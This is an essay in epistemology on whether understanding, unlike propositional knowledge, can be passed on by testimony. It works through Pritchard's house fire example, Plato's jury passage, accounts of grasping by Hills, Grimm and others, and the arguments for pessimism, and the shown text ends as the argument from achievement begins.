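# Whether understanding, unlike knowledge, can be passed on by testimony

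## What knowledge, understanding and testimony are, and what the claim says

Much of what people know comes from others, through conversation, books and the news. Philosophers who study knowledge mostly agree that a person can come to know something simply because somebody who knows it said so. Many of them deny that understanding can be passed on in the same way. Duncan Pritchard published the standard illustration in 2010. A father who understands why the family's house burned down truthfully tells his young son that the cause was faulty wiring. The son believes him but has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire. The son seems to know what caused the fire but not to understand why the house burned down.

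Whether the story supports any general conclusion about understanding depends on what its words mean, and philosophers use several of them more narrowly than ordinary speakers do.

### The terms

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which one person tells another something, not only for statements in court (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemology of Testimony*). When a guard tells a passenger that the train is late, and the passenger believes it because the guard says so, the passenger gains propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, also counts knowing where one left one's phone as propositional knowledge, even though the phrase doesn't contain the word "that".

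A speaker transmits knowledge or understanding when a hearer, by accepting what the speaker says, comes to have the same knowledge or understanding as the speaker. For example, a guard who knows that the train is late tells a passenger, who believes him and now knows it too. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, uses a corkscrew to explore how much work the hearer can do before this no longer counts as transmission. If a host asks for a corkscrew and a guest hands him one, the guest has given him a corkscrew. If the guest hands him loose levers and screws instead, the host will think he is joking. The more assembly the recipient has to do, the less he seems to have been given the object. Grimm calls the first kind of exchange pure transmission and the second some-work-required transmission. On the picture he goes on to criticise, a hearer receives propositional knowledge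 whole, like the finished corkscrew, but has to assemble understanding from parts.

Understanding why something is so means grasping the reasons or causes that make it so, not just believing a correct statement of them. A woman whose coffee has just spilled understands why when she connects the spill with her knee hitting the table. Accounts of grasping differ in ways that matter later, but for now it can mean seeing or using for oneself the connection between a fact and what explains it.

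Most philosophers take understanding why to be factive, as knowledge is, meaning that a person can be in that state only if what it is about is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* illustrates this with another of Pritchard's fire examples. A man believes that an arsonist burned his house down, but the cause was faulty wiring. He does not understand why his house burned down, even if his story about the arsonist is perfectly coherent. He may still have a sense of understanding, the feeling that something now makes sense, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether he understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) observes that bad explanations can produce plenty of this feeling, with conspiracy theorists as the obvious example.

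Objectual understanding is understanding of a subject or thing as a whole, such as baseball, quantum mechanics or New York City. It is less clear that this kind must be factive. In an example from Catherine Elgin, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a second grader believes that human beings descended from apes. Strictly speaking, they descended from an ancestor they share with the other great apes, so one of the child's central beliefs is false. Yet the child seems to understand something about evolution.

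The boundary between the two kinds of understanding is not sharp either. Hazlett asks whether anyone could understand the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains without understanding why or how the Comanche dominated them. His closest example is someone who understands how they held power but has no idea why they sought it, and he says this person understands the dominance only in part. He does not discuss some other things that are also called understanding, such as understanding what paw paw fruit tastes like or what the word "gingerbread" means.

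In the house fire case, Pritchard concluded that the boy knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and therefore knows why it burned down, but doesn't understand why. Hazlett objects that this conclusion mixes two methods, using intuition to judge that the boy lacks understanding but a theory to judge that he knows why. On that theory, knowing why something happened is the same as knowing that it happened because of such-and-such. Going by intuition alone, Hazlett thinks, someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say that he doesn't really know why the house burned down, since he can't make sense of how wiring could do it. He could also say that he does understand why (it was the wiring) but doesn't understand how the fire started. The philosopher Alison Hills has claimed that most people find it perfectly natural to say that someone knows why but doesn't understand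 why. Hazlett replies that it would be interesting to test this.

This objection weakens the case less than it might appear to. The case requires only that the boy has gained the propositional knowledge that faulty wiring caused the fire, but not his father's understanding. It does not depend on whether he also "knows why". He may understand a little, but he still cannot connect wiring with fire as his father can, and transmission requires that the hearer end up with what the speaker had.

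### Pessimism, and Boyd's Indirectness

Pessimism is the view that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the way it transmits propositional knowledge. Optimism is the view that it can, at least sometimes. I have shortened both labels from those of Hazlett, who regards pessimism as the standard or traditional position and counts himself among its critics.

Pessimism is a claim about how understanding differs from knowledge. Pessimists and optimists both assume that people get propositional knowledge from one another by testimony, but they disagree about whether understanding is different. An optimist can therefore look for people who gain understanding from a remark as easily as the passenger learns about the train, or argue that gaining knowledge from a speaker is harder than the passenger's case suggests. Failures of teaching do little by themselves to support pessimism, because students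 often leave a lecture without knowing what the lecturer said, just as they often leave without understanding it.

The claim compares understanding with propositional knowledge in particular. People also know how to ride a bicycle, but hardly anyone thinks a rider can pass on that knowledge by describing it. Nor is it obvious that someone who knows what tobacco smells like can give another person that knowledge by telling them. Hazlett points out that if pessimists compared understanding with these kinds of knowledge, they would have no apparent asymmetry to explain.

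Pessimists can also accept that speech helps people to understand, but they deny that it does so directly. A baseball example from Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, illustrates the distinction. Two people are watching a game, and only one of them knows baseball well. With a runner on third base and two outs, the pitcher deliberately throws four balls wide, which gives the batter a free trip to first base. The novice can't see why a pitcher would give his opponent anything. His companion explains that the batter is an extremely good hitter who might well bring the runner home, while the next batter is relatively poor. The pitcher needs only one more out to end the inning, so he does better to put the good hitter on first base and pitch to the weaker one.

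The novice now knows several new things directly from what his companion said. On a view that Boyd describes and rejects, he does not yet understand the pitcher's decision. He has to put the pieces together himself, perhaps with the help of other things he knows about the game. If he succeeds, testimony was an indirect source of his understanding, because it supplied the materials. The general thesis, which Boyd calls Indirectness, is that testimony is never a direct source of understanding and can at most lay the groundwork from which a hearer may come to understand. Boyd thinks that hearers can acquire some kinds of understanding directly, and that Indirectness looks true because philosophers tend to choose examples of things that are hard to understand.

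Whether testimony is a "direct" source of knowledge is a separate question from whether it is a "basic" one, which depends on whether a hearer's justification for believing a speaker always reduces to justification of some other sort. Boyd notes that philosophers on both sides of the dispute about basicness would accept that testimony is a direct source of knowledge. Given that premise, Indirectness entails pessimism, since it puts testimony in one relation to knowledge and in another to understanding. Pessimism does not entail Indirectness, because a pessimist could in principle locate the difference somewhere else.

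In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) makes a related distinction between two methods of teaching, which she calls transmission and propagation. Transmission is classic learning from testimony and gives the hearer second-hand knowledge, whereas propagation gives the hearer first-hand knowledge. A teacher may use words in both, so the fact that a teacher is talking does not show which method they are using.

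Some of the disagreement is about the word "transmit", but pessimists and optimists really differ over whether understanding passes from speaker to hearer in the way that knowledge does, such as knowledge that a train is late. Tanigawa (2025), in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, defends the pessimist view that it does not. In the same talk, he says he has no objection to calling it transmission when testimony plays a central role in someone's coming to understand. These positions are consistent, because a person can accept that understanding is passed on in some loose sense while denying that it is passed on as knowledge is.

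### From Plato's jury to the modern claim

Pessimism is usually traced to a short passage in Plato's *Theaetetus* (201a–c), a dialogue that probably dates from about 369 BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*. In the passage (Fowler's translation, 1921), Socrates tests the proposal that knowledge is just true opinion by considering a trial for a robbery or an assault that no eyewitness saw. Nobody could properly teach the judges (an Athenian jury) what happened in the short time the water-clock allows, but the speakers can still persuade them. If the opinion the jurors are persuaded of is true, they have judged correctly, on hearsay and without knowledge. Socrates concludes that true opinion and knowledge are different.

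*Learning from Theaetetus* (Longworth 2015) sets out a difficulty that the scholar Myles Burnyeat found in Socrates' argument about the jurors. Socrates gives two reasons why they lack knowledge. One is that the speakers have too little time to teach them, which suggests that the jurors could have learned with more time. The other is that only an eyewitness could know such a thing, in which case no amount of teaching would help. The second reason is also hard to accept in itself, because it seems to imply that a woman who saw a robbery could never let anyone else know about it by telling them.

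Most philosophers today would say that she could. So if the jury passage concerns knowledge in the modern sense, it looks like a mistake, and it isn't pessimism, which accepts that testimony transmits knowledge. The link to pessimism depends on how the Greek word *episteme* is translated. For several decades, scholars including Burnyeat have argued that "understanding" is a better translation than "knowledge". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person can know that it is raining just by looking, even if they know almost nothing about rain, whereas *episteme* is harder to acquire and involves seeing how things connect.

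Even on that translation, the jury is an awkward example. The jurors did not see the robbery, and seeing a robbery is not much like grasping an explanation. A passage from Plato's *Republic* that Longworth also quotes fits better. In it, Socrates denies that education puts knowledge into souls as one might put sight into blind eyes. He says the pupil can already see, and the educator's job is to get him to look in the right direction.

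Burnyeat himself concluded from this material that understanding "is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is" (1980, quoted by Grimm), which is almost exactly the view now called pessimism. In 1987 he added the example of a pupil who learns on good authority that certain propositions make up a proof of a theorem. The pupil then knows, in the ordinary sense, that they do, but seeing how the steps hang together is "something one can only do for oneself". Jonathan Barnes, another scholar of ancient philosophy, disagreed, arguing in 1980 that testimony can transmit understanding.

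Contemporary epistemologists took up the idea. Linda Zagzebski stated it most bluntly in 2008, in a passage that Boyd quotes, saying that people can acquire knowledge by testimony but not understanding. She allows that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, in the hope that the student will come to understand as well, and Boyd builds this one exception into Indirectness.

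Hills wrote in 2009 that testimony is "not usually" a good way of acquiring understanding, which leaves room for exceptions. She then made a stronger claim, that understanding why something is so cannot stand in the same relation to testimony as knowing why does. Her first sentence is about moral understanding, a narrower subject than later discussion suggests. Boyd quotes it with an ellipsis in place of the word "moral", while Tanigawa quotes it in full. Hills was writing about whether to take moral views on trust. Citing that sentence to support a thesis about non-moral subjects, such as house fires and baseball, stretches it, although she did defend a general account of understanding why in later work.

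Pritchard, as Boyd says, does not argue explicitly that people cannot acquire understanding through testimony. He supplied the house fire example and an account of understanding as an achievement, meaning a success that is due to ability and that involves either overcoming a significant obstacle or exercising a significant level of ability. Carter and Gordon explain in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* that he wanted to show that understanding why has a distinctive value that philosophers often mistakenly credit to knowledge. His account easily suggests that nobody can achieve anything merely by being told, and Hazlett reconstructs an argument for pessimism along those lines.

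Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, calls the idea a widespread intuition. Widespread intuitions can be wrong, so the first question is whether pessimism is true. The house fire example cannot settle that alone, since it shows only that one sentence did not give a small boy understanding.

If pessimism were true, it might explain why many people feel uneasy about taking moral views on trust. It might also explain why long written explanations of catastrophic risk from AI leave many readers unconvinced, though readers can also stay unconvinced because an argument is bad. A further question is whether pessimism would entitle someone who has failed to persuade others to reply that he sees something he cannot show them. The father in Pritchard's story could say this to his son and be right, but the man who wrongly blames an arsonist could say it just as sincerely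 and be wrong.

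## What it takes to grasp why something is true

The father in Pritchard's story has something his son lacks, which philosophers usually call a grasp of the connection between the wiring and the fire. "Grasp" is a metaphor, and in his entry on understanding for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, Grimm describes two ways people grasp physical things. They grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, and they grasp a simple system of levers by moving one lever and seeing what else moves. Grimm thinks the levers are the better model for understanding. Hills similarly thinks that someone who grasps a connection has it under their control and can manipulate it.

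### Hills's six abilities

Hills (2016) explains what this control involves in *Understanding Why*. To understand why the house burned down, the father must correctly judge that it burned down and that faulty wiring is the reason. He must also have six abilities, at least in suitable circumstances.

Someone who understands why a house burned down can follow an explanation of the fire, such as a fire officer's account of a loose connection behind the kitchen wall, and can explain the fire in his own words. Given that the wiring was faulty, he can conclude that the house burned down, or probably did. Given that the house burned down, he can identify faulty wiring as the reason. He can also reason in both directions about similar cases. If he sees a frayed cord on a neighbour's heater, he can conclude that the heater may catch fire, and if he hears that the heater caught fire, he can trace the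 fire to the frayed cord.

Some of these abilities are much easier to acquire than others. From the one sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring", the son can infer the fire from the wiring and give the wiring as the reason for the fire. He can also reword the sentence slightly and say that bad wires caused it. But he can't say anything about the heater. The ability to handle similar cases is mostly what separates him from his father, and it is also the vaguest item on the list, because it is unclear how similar a case has to be. A frayed cord is very similar to faulty wiring, but a phone battery that overheats in a parked car is less so, and plenty of people who understand well enough why a house burned down couldn't explain the battery.

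### Other accounts of grasping

On Grimm's own, simpler account, grasping how the parts of something depend on one another means being able to anticipate how changes in one part would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. He takes this from the philosopher James Woodward, who ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who grasps why the coffee spilled can say whether a gentler bump would have spilled it too. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), Grimm adds that this would explain why people value understanding so highly. If you know what an outcome depends on, you are in a good position to bring it about or prevent it.

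Zagzebski (2001) holds in *Recovering Understanding* that to understand is to comprehend a structure, such as a car, a piece of music, a person's character or a network of causes. She thinks people represent such structures non-propositionally, for example in a diagram or a mental picture. Elsewhere she describes understanding as grasping how parts relate to other parts and perhaps to the whole. On this view, the father sees how the supply, the loose connection and the dry timber behind the wall fit together. An electrician might see this at a glance but be hopeless at explaining it. Zagzebski could still say that the electrician understands, but Hills might not, because she wants an explanation in the electrician's own words.

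Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science, equates grasping with reliably evaluating rival explanations. Someone who grasps why the house burned down has considered the plausible causes (arson, a candle, a gas leak, faulty wiring), compared them using the evidence, and settled on the wiring because of that comparison.

These accounts can differ on how well the same person understands. An investigator might rule out arson and gas from the pattern of the burns but have little idea how a loose connection gets hot. A retired electrician might know exactly how it gets hot but rely on the investigator to know that it caused this fire. On Khalifa's account the investigator understands the fire better, while on Grimm's the electrician does. The accounts also differ on what a hearer still lacks if he is told only the accepted explanation. On Khalifa's, he lacks the comparison with the rejected alternatives.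 On Grimm's, he lacks the answers to a range of what-if questions, which it seems a speaker could supply.

### A fire with three conditions

Suppose, as a toy example, that a fire needs faulty wiring, a live current and flammable material nearby, and that it always starts when all three are present. Each condition can be present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and only one of them gives a fire. Suppose also that the son has only the sentence "faulty wiring causes fire" to go on, and takes it to mean that there is a fire whenever the wiring is faulty and not otherwise.

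| Faulty wiring | Live current | Flammable material | Is there a fire? | The son's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (right) |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No (right) |
| No | Yes | No | No | No (right) |
| No | No | Yes | No | No (right) |
| No | No | No | No | No (right) |

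The son gets five right and three wrong. All three mistakes are in cases where the wiring is faulty but something else a fire needs is missing. For instance, he expects a fire in a house with the power cut off.

But the score is not a good measure of how much he grasps, because a child who knows nothing about fires and answers "no" every time gets seven out of eight. Starting from the actual fire and removing one condition at a time reveals more. The son sees that sound wiring would have prevented the fire, but he thinks that cutting the power or clearing away the flammable material would have made no difference, so he is right about one change out of three. The child who always answers "no" is right about all three, but only because he never expects a fire, including the one that happened.

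Now suppose the father reads out the whole table, and the son trusts him and memorizes it. The son can answer all eight questions correctly, and he learned every answer through testimony. If giving correct answers about these three conditions were enough to grasp why the house burned down, he would now grasp it.

That seems too generous. Grimm speaks of anticipating what would happen, and a child who recites the sixth line of a table isn't anticipating anything. Hills's list gives a more definite reason for doubt. Suppose someone asks the son about the heater, which is plugged in against a curtain and has a frayed cord. He may have no answer, since he learned only about the wiring in a house. Or he may see that the heater is the same sort of case, but then he has made that connection himself rather than getting it from his father.

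Adding air as a fourth condition has a similar effect. There are now sixteen combinations, and again only one gives a fire. The father can fill in the new table himself, because he knows that things need air to burn. The son's table has no column for air. If he ignores air, he gets fifteen of the sixteen right and goes wrong only when everything except air is present. If he sticks strictly to what he learned, he has no answer for the eight combinations without air, so his father must read out eight more lines, and a fifth condition would add another sixteen.

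But if the son has noticed that a fire starts only when everything on the list is present, one more sentence ("it needs air as well") lets him fill in all sixteen lines. His father could also have told him that rule, so the example doesn't show that the difference between them can't be put into words. The son still doesn't know why these conditions are on the list. He doesn't know that current heats a bad connection, or that enough heat will set timber alight, so he can't judge whether damp plaster or a working fuse would make a difference. His father could explain that too. Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether any amount of such explaining could by itself give him the ability, or whether he must always add something of his own.

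### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

At each step in the example, the father seems to have known something that the son did not. Some philosophers think this extra knowledge is the only difference between them. Peter Lipton, whom Grimm quotes, held that a person who understands has more knowledge of the ordinary sort, namely knowledge of causes, rather than a superior form of knowledge. John Greco holds that understanding is systematic knowledge of what depends on what, which includes causation and other kinds of dependence. Christoph Kelp identifies understanding a whole subject with comprehensive and well-connected knowledge of it.

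Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends a strong form of the view. As Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* describes it, a person understands why something is so if and only if they have enough knowledge of why it is so. Palmira argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and that Sliwa's view leads to a vicious infinite regress.

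One objection to treating understanding as knowledge involves luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader who picks up an accurate history of the Comanche when almost every other book within reach is full of errors. Many philosophers would deny that she knows what she has read, since she could easily have picked up one of the others. Kvanvig thinks she can still understand why the Comanche dominated the southern plains. In his view, understanding depends on how she connects her true beliefs, not on where she got them. If he is right, there can be understanding without knowledge.

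Grimm replies that the case conflates two situations. If the author of the accurate book did no proper research and hit on the truth by chance, the reader neither knows nor understands. If the author is an expert and only the neighbouring books are bad, Grimm thinks the reader may well do both. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random, and only one of the books gives the right capital of Austria. In Hawthorne's experience, people who hear the story say that the child whose book reads "Vienna" knows the capital. Grimm then adds more luck to the original case by supposing that the reader has already believed twenty books of lies on other subjects. This makes people less willing to say that she knows about the Comanche, but also less willing to say that she understands.

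I find Grimm convincing about the careless author. The case of the expert among bad books is harder, and Pritchard disagrees with him there, holding that the reader understands but does not know. The question of testimony doesn't depend on the answer. As Boyd observes in *Testifying Understanding*, a state compatible with more luck should, if anything, be easier to acquire from a speaker.

Grimm himself raises a more serious difficulty. All the gauges in his Volkswagen stop working, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He has every reason to accept this, but no idea how a bad switch could stop the gauges. A student who accepts a proof on trust, like Burnyeat's pupil, is in the same position. The teacher can add that the key is that one element is divisible by another, and the student can accept that too. In Grimm's words, you can "pile up assents as high as you like without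 getting a grasping". If knowledge is true, well-grounded assent, then understanding seems to be something else.

Grimm answers that some beliefs involve more than assent. Two people can both know that 2 + 2 = 4, one because an authority said so and the other because she sees that it could not be otherwise. The second person still has knowledge, and Grimm thinks understanding is likewise a kind of knowledge, one that combines grasping with assent. In later work he still described understanding as "knowledge of causes" but denied that such knowledge has to be propositional.

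This is a reasonable answer, but it means that calling understanding a kind of knowledge tells us very little about testimony. Even if understanding is a kind of knowledge, and people acquire knowledge through testimony, it doesn't follow that they can acquire some understanding that way. Boyd, who is an optimist, admits that understanding might be one of the kinds of knowledge that testimony cannot supply. On Grimm's account that is a real possibility, but it looks less likely if understanding is only a matter of knowing more propositions, as Lipton's remark suggests.

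Lawler (2018), in *Understanding why, knowing why, and cognitive achievements*, distinguishes knowing why from understanding why differently. Knowing that the fire depended on the faulty wiring is enough to know why the house burned down, but understanding why also requires the part of the explanation that establishes this dependence. On this view, the son doesn't understand because he is missing the part about the heat.

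Hazlett, on the other hand, doubts that knowing why and understanding why are different. If it sounds right to say that the boy doesn't really know why the house burned down, Hazlett is willing to give up the theory that knowing the cause is enough for knowing why. He also asks whether knowing how Turkish politics works is any different from understanding how it works. Sliwa could welcome this, since on her view anyone who has one has the other. But even if knowing why and understanding why are the same, the boy may have neither, and may have learned from his father only that faulty wiring was the cause.

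### Truth, and the difference between a theory and the world

Knowledge is factive, so anyone who thinks understanding is a kind of knowledge must think it is factive too. Grimm defends this with a case much like that of the man who wrongly blames an arsonist. You find your refrigerator warm and its cord unplugged, and you think you understand why it stopped working. In fact it had a short circuit, and someone unplugged it because they feared a fire.

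Zagzebski disagrees. She argues that understanding requires grasping connections and using certain skills, neither of which guarantees truth. In 2001 she also claimed that understanding is transparent, so that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". The refrigerator example is a problem for both claims, at least for understanding of the natural world, because you would have had the same thoughts if the cord really had been the cause. Grimm allows that transparency may be plausible for some other things, such as our understanding of concepts.

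Grimm, following Wesley Salmon, says that someone whose explanation is wrong can still have subjective understanding, which means grasping a story that fits their picture of the world. In his companion entry, a shaman in the coffee shop believes that he made the cup spill by willing it to. People have humoured him for years, so he has some (misleading) evidence of his powers. His explanation fits with everything else he believes, and he can even say what would have happened if he had not willed the spill. Objective understanding also requires the story to be more or less correct. The father in the house fire case has objective understanding, which pessimists say he cannot pass on.

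Catherine Elgin's reasons for doubting factivity come from science and are harder to dismiss. To explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, physicists use a model in which molecules are points and do not attract one another at a distance. Real molecules are not like that. If the model helps people understand gases, then some understanding seems to involve falsehoods, and even to benefit from them. One reply is that physicists accept the model only with a qualification. They say that a gas would behave in a certain way if molecules were points, and this conditional claim may be true. Grimm describes this kind of qualified assent, but he leaves open how knowing about an imaginary gas helps anyone understand a real one. The reply does not help the shaman's case, since he believes his story without qualification.

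A similar qualification allows people to understand theories that are false. Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist, held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. He understood the theory very well and could say, for example, that a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air can hold no more phlogiston. But he didn't understand why the candle goes out, because there is no phlogiston. A historian of chemistry today might understand the theory as well as Priestley did without believing it.

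Understanding a theory requires being right about what it claims and implies, but understanding why something is true requires being right about the world. Likewise, a reader can follow an argument, restate it, and identify exactly which premises its conclusion depends on, yet still reject it. If the reader is right to reject it, there may be nothing further to understand, since nobody understands why a false conclusion is true.

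Whether understanding is factive does not decide whether a speaker can transmit it, though. Boyd points out that people acquire from speakers both knowledge, which is factive, and mere beliefs, which are not.

### Degrees of understanding

Understanding comes in degrees, although so far the son has either understood or not. An anonymous reviewer of Grimm's 2006 paper objected that the driver with the dead gauges does understand something, namely that if the switch had not been bad, the gauges would not have been dead. Grimm was sympathetic, and suggests that a person may already need some of the ability to answer what-if questions in order to accept "A because of B" in a meaningful way and not just mouth the words.

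The son with his one sentence is in the same position. He was right that sound wiring would have prevented the fire, but wrong about the current and the flammable material. He would understand more if he learned the general rule, and more still if he learned about heat. His father understands more than that, and an electrician understands more than his father. There is no settled account of what makes one person's understanding deeper than another's. Grimm mentions the possibility that it consists in seeing the event as an instance of a wider pattern. Kelp measures understanding of a subject by how close a person comes to complete and fully connected knowledge of it.

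For this reason, there may not be a plain yes-or-no answer to whether the boy understands why the house burned down. The answer depends partly on how much the person asking requires. "Faulty wiring" may be all a clerk needs for an insurance form, but it would not be enough for someone rewiring the house. By contrast, a passenger who believes the guard's news that a train is late seems to get all of it at once.

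## The arguments that understanding cannot be passed on by telling

The guard's remark gives the passenger the guard's knowledge of the delay, but the son is still well short of understanding the fire after hearing his father's remark. Most arguments for pessimism rest on the claim that understanding requires something nobody can acquire from a speaker's word, such as seeing a connection or having an ability.

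Hazlett points out that this form of reasoning is invalid as it stands. To know that the train is late, the passenger needs the concept of a train. The guard can't give him that concept by announcing a delay, but he can still give him the knowledge. Similarly, anyone who knows that the train is late can work out that it isn't on time, but the guard doesn't transmit the ability to draw that conclusion. So pessimists have to find a part of understanding itself that telling can't pass on, not just something that people need before they can understand or can do once they understand.

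### Seeing how the steps connect

Myles Burnyeat and Alexander Nehamas, both writing about Plato in the 1980s, started from the idea that understanding is a matter of connections. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding why something is so consists, at least partly, in seeing how it connects with what explains it.
2. Nobody can see a connection simply by accepting another person's word that it holds.
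3. So nobody can come to understand why something is so simply by accepting another person's word.

Since people can know things simply by accepting another person's word, the conclusion would give pessimists the contrast they need.

Burnyeat's pupil, who accepts a proof on his teacher's authority, illustrates the second premise. Suppose the proof is that the sum of two odd numbers is even. An odd number is twice some whole number, plus one, so the two numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is even. The pupil believes every line because the teacher vouches for it, but doesn't see why 2a + 2b + 2 equals 2(a + b + 1). The teacher states a rule: if every term in a sum is a multiple of 2, you can take the 2 outside a bracket. The pupil believes the rule too, but he still has to see that it fits this sum. If the teacher tells him that it does,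 he has one more sentence to believe. However many sentences the teacher adds, at some point the pupil must apply a rule himself.

Nehamas, whom Grimm quotes, similarly observed that someone might state the rules for getting from one item of knowledge to the next, but could not by doing so pass on the ability to follow and apply them. Pessimists can use this to answer Greco, who asks why testimony should fail to transmit understanding if understanding is just systematic knowledge of causes. They can reply that further testimony gives the pupil more to believe, but the pupil still has to apply it himself.

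Hazlett objects that people must also do their own believing. Nobody else can believe for the passenger that the train is late. If "only you can see it" just means that the seeing has to happen in your own mind, it doesn't distinguish understanding from knowledge.

Pessimists can reply that the two states differ in what they rest on. The passenger's belief rests on the guard's word, so he would have to give it up if he found out that the guard was an impostor. A pupil who sees that 2a + 2b + 2 equals 2(a + b + 1) no longer needs the teacher's word, and would see it just as well if the teacher turned out to be a fraud with no training in mathematics.

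Another worry is that the regress of rules proves too much. The passenger also needs to apply rules, for instance to work out that he will miss his connection, and no announcement can give him the ability to do that. But he knows that the train is late before he works out anything further, whereas the pupil doesn't understand the step in the proof until he can make it, because understanding the step amounts to making it with insight.

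This defence works best for mathematics, where a person can check a connection just by thinking about it. Nobody can tell just by thinking that a loose electrical connection gets hot. The father in Pritchard's story presumably learned that from somebody, and if his source turned out to be a fraud, he would have reason to doubt his own explanation of the fire. He sees for himself only how the facts fit together once he has accepted them. Hazlett leaves mathematical understanding out of his discussion because it raises further questions, so his criticisms do not directly address the cases where Burnyeat's argument is most convincing.

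### Abilities and practice

Zagzebski and Hills have argued from abilities instead:

1. Understanding is, at least partly, an ability or a set of abilities.
2. Testimony cannot transmit abilities, which people acquire through practice.
3. So testimony cannot transmit understanding.

To get a contrast with knowledge, pessimists must also assume that propositional knowledge is not itself an ability, which some philosophers deny.

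The most important of Hills's six abilities for this argument is drawing conclusions about new cases. Hills thinks this sort of control over an explanation comes from practice, and she compares it with practical skills. Hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bike from a textbook, and when an expert's words do help, the learner is usually practising too.

Philosophers who study know-how have made the same comparison. Adam Carter and Ted Poston contrast two inferences, which Grimm adapts. In the first, Xingming knows that Fordham is in the Bronx and tells Raphael, so Raphael now knows it. In the second, Xingming knows how to ride a bike and tells Raphael how, so Raphael now knows how to ride a bike. Only the first inference looks good. Carter and Pritchard give the example of David, who can play a difficult guitar riff and tells Roger how to do it. Roger may believe everything David says, but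 that won't make him able to play the riff.

Grimm thinks philosophers have drawn too much from a narrow range of examples. A near-beginner in the kitchen can make a passable chicken tikka masala by following spoken steps, and someone who has never mixed a cocktail can learn to make a Tom Collins the same way. Carter and Poston reply to cases like these with the example of an expert fisherman who learns from a friend how to tie a new knot, the Bimini Twist. In their view, the friend gives the fisherman information, which he uses to apply his existing skill with knots to a new case. Grimm answers that this can't be true of the novice cook, who has barely any cooking skill to apply. The novice does know how to follow directions, but it would be odd to count making a curry and mixing a Tom Collins as parts of that one skill.

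Grimm is right that the novice cook has learned to do something new. But Roger can follow directions too, and he still can't play the riff. The difference is probably that the cook could already do each step in the recipe, such as chopping an onion or stirring a pan, while Roger can't yet make the finger movements David describes. A speaker can therefore give a hearer a new ability when it consists of things the hearer can already do.

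Hazlett's own example is a lesson from the chef Jacques Pépin. If you lightly touch your index finger to your thumb and press the muscle below the thumb, you feel how firm rare meat is. Adding the middle finger gives you medium rare, the ring finger medium, and the little finger well done. According to Hazlett, you can now test how well meat is cooked and get it right the first time, without practice.

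If the method works as well as Hazlett says, some abilities do come without practice, but this one may not come from Pépin's word alone. You take his word that rare meat feels like *this*, but you learn what "this" is by pressing your own hand, and you could already tell a firmer thing from a softer one. Somebody with no feeling in their fingers could believe the whole lesson and be no better at testing a steak. Pépin supplied one piece of information to people who already had the other abilities they needed, as the friend did for the fisherman. The son in the house fire case lacks the other abilities he would need.

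Hazlett also denies that understanding is even partly an ability. People who understand why the climate is changing can explain it well, say what would have happened if the world had burned something other than fossil fuels, and predict what would follow from a new policy. Hazlett accepts this but thinks they can do these things because they understand, which would make the abilities consequences of understanding rather than parts of it.

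One difficulty for Hazlett is that people often come to understand something by explaining it, which might suggest that the ability to explain comes before understanding. He replies with the example of a guest in a dark hotel room who doesn't know where the light switch is and gropes along the wall until she finds it. Now she knows where it is, and so she is able to find it. Similarly, he says, a person may come to understand something by explaining it, and only then have the ability to explain it.

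Hazlett relies heavily on the word "because". But we say that a man can lift a heavy box because he is strong, even though being strong is largely a matter of being able to lift heavy things. Similarly, "She can predict the effects of the policy because she understands the climate" could be true even if understanding the climate is largely a matter of being able to make such predictions.

A better test is to remove the abilities and see whether any understanding remains. The electrician who is hopeless at explaining things still seems to understand why the house burned down, so the ability to put an explanation into words looks separable from understanding. But if he also had no idea whether cutting the power would have prevented the fire, and saw no danger in a frayed cord, there would be little reason to say he understood why the house burned down, even if he remembered a correct explanation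 word for word. Hazlett could reply that the missing abilities are only evidence that the electrician lacks understanding, but he would then have to say what else the electrician lacks. Zagzebski's mental picture of a structure is one candidate, but a person who can't use such a picture to answer any question doesn't seem to understand much. Some of Hills's abilities are probably consequences of understanding, and others are probably part of it.

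Even if all these abilities were consequences of understanding, pessimists would still have an argument. The passenger's ability to infer that a late train isn't on time causes no trouble, because he has it before the guard speaks. But if understanding always brought an ability that he could get only through practice, and telling never did, then telling could not produce understanding. Hazlett recognises this threat and answers it with the cooking lesson. So the argument from ability depends mainly on whether the relevant abilities always take practice, and the examples suggest that they don't.

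### Jenny and the passer-by

The argument from achievement, which Hazlett draws out of Pritchard's account, runs as follows:

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a person gets by testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. So nobody gets understanding by testimony.

Pritchard thinks that knowledge involves at most a weak achievement, which is any success due to ability. He thinks understanding involves a more demanding kind, which he calls a strong achievement.

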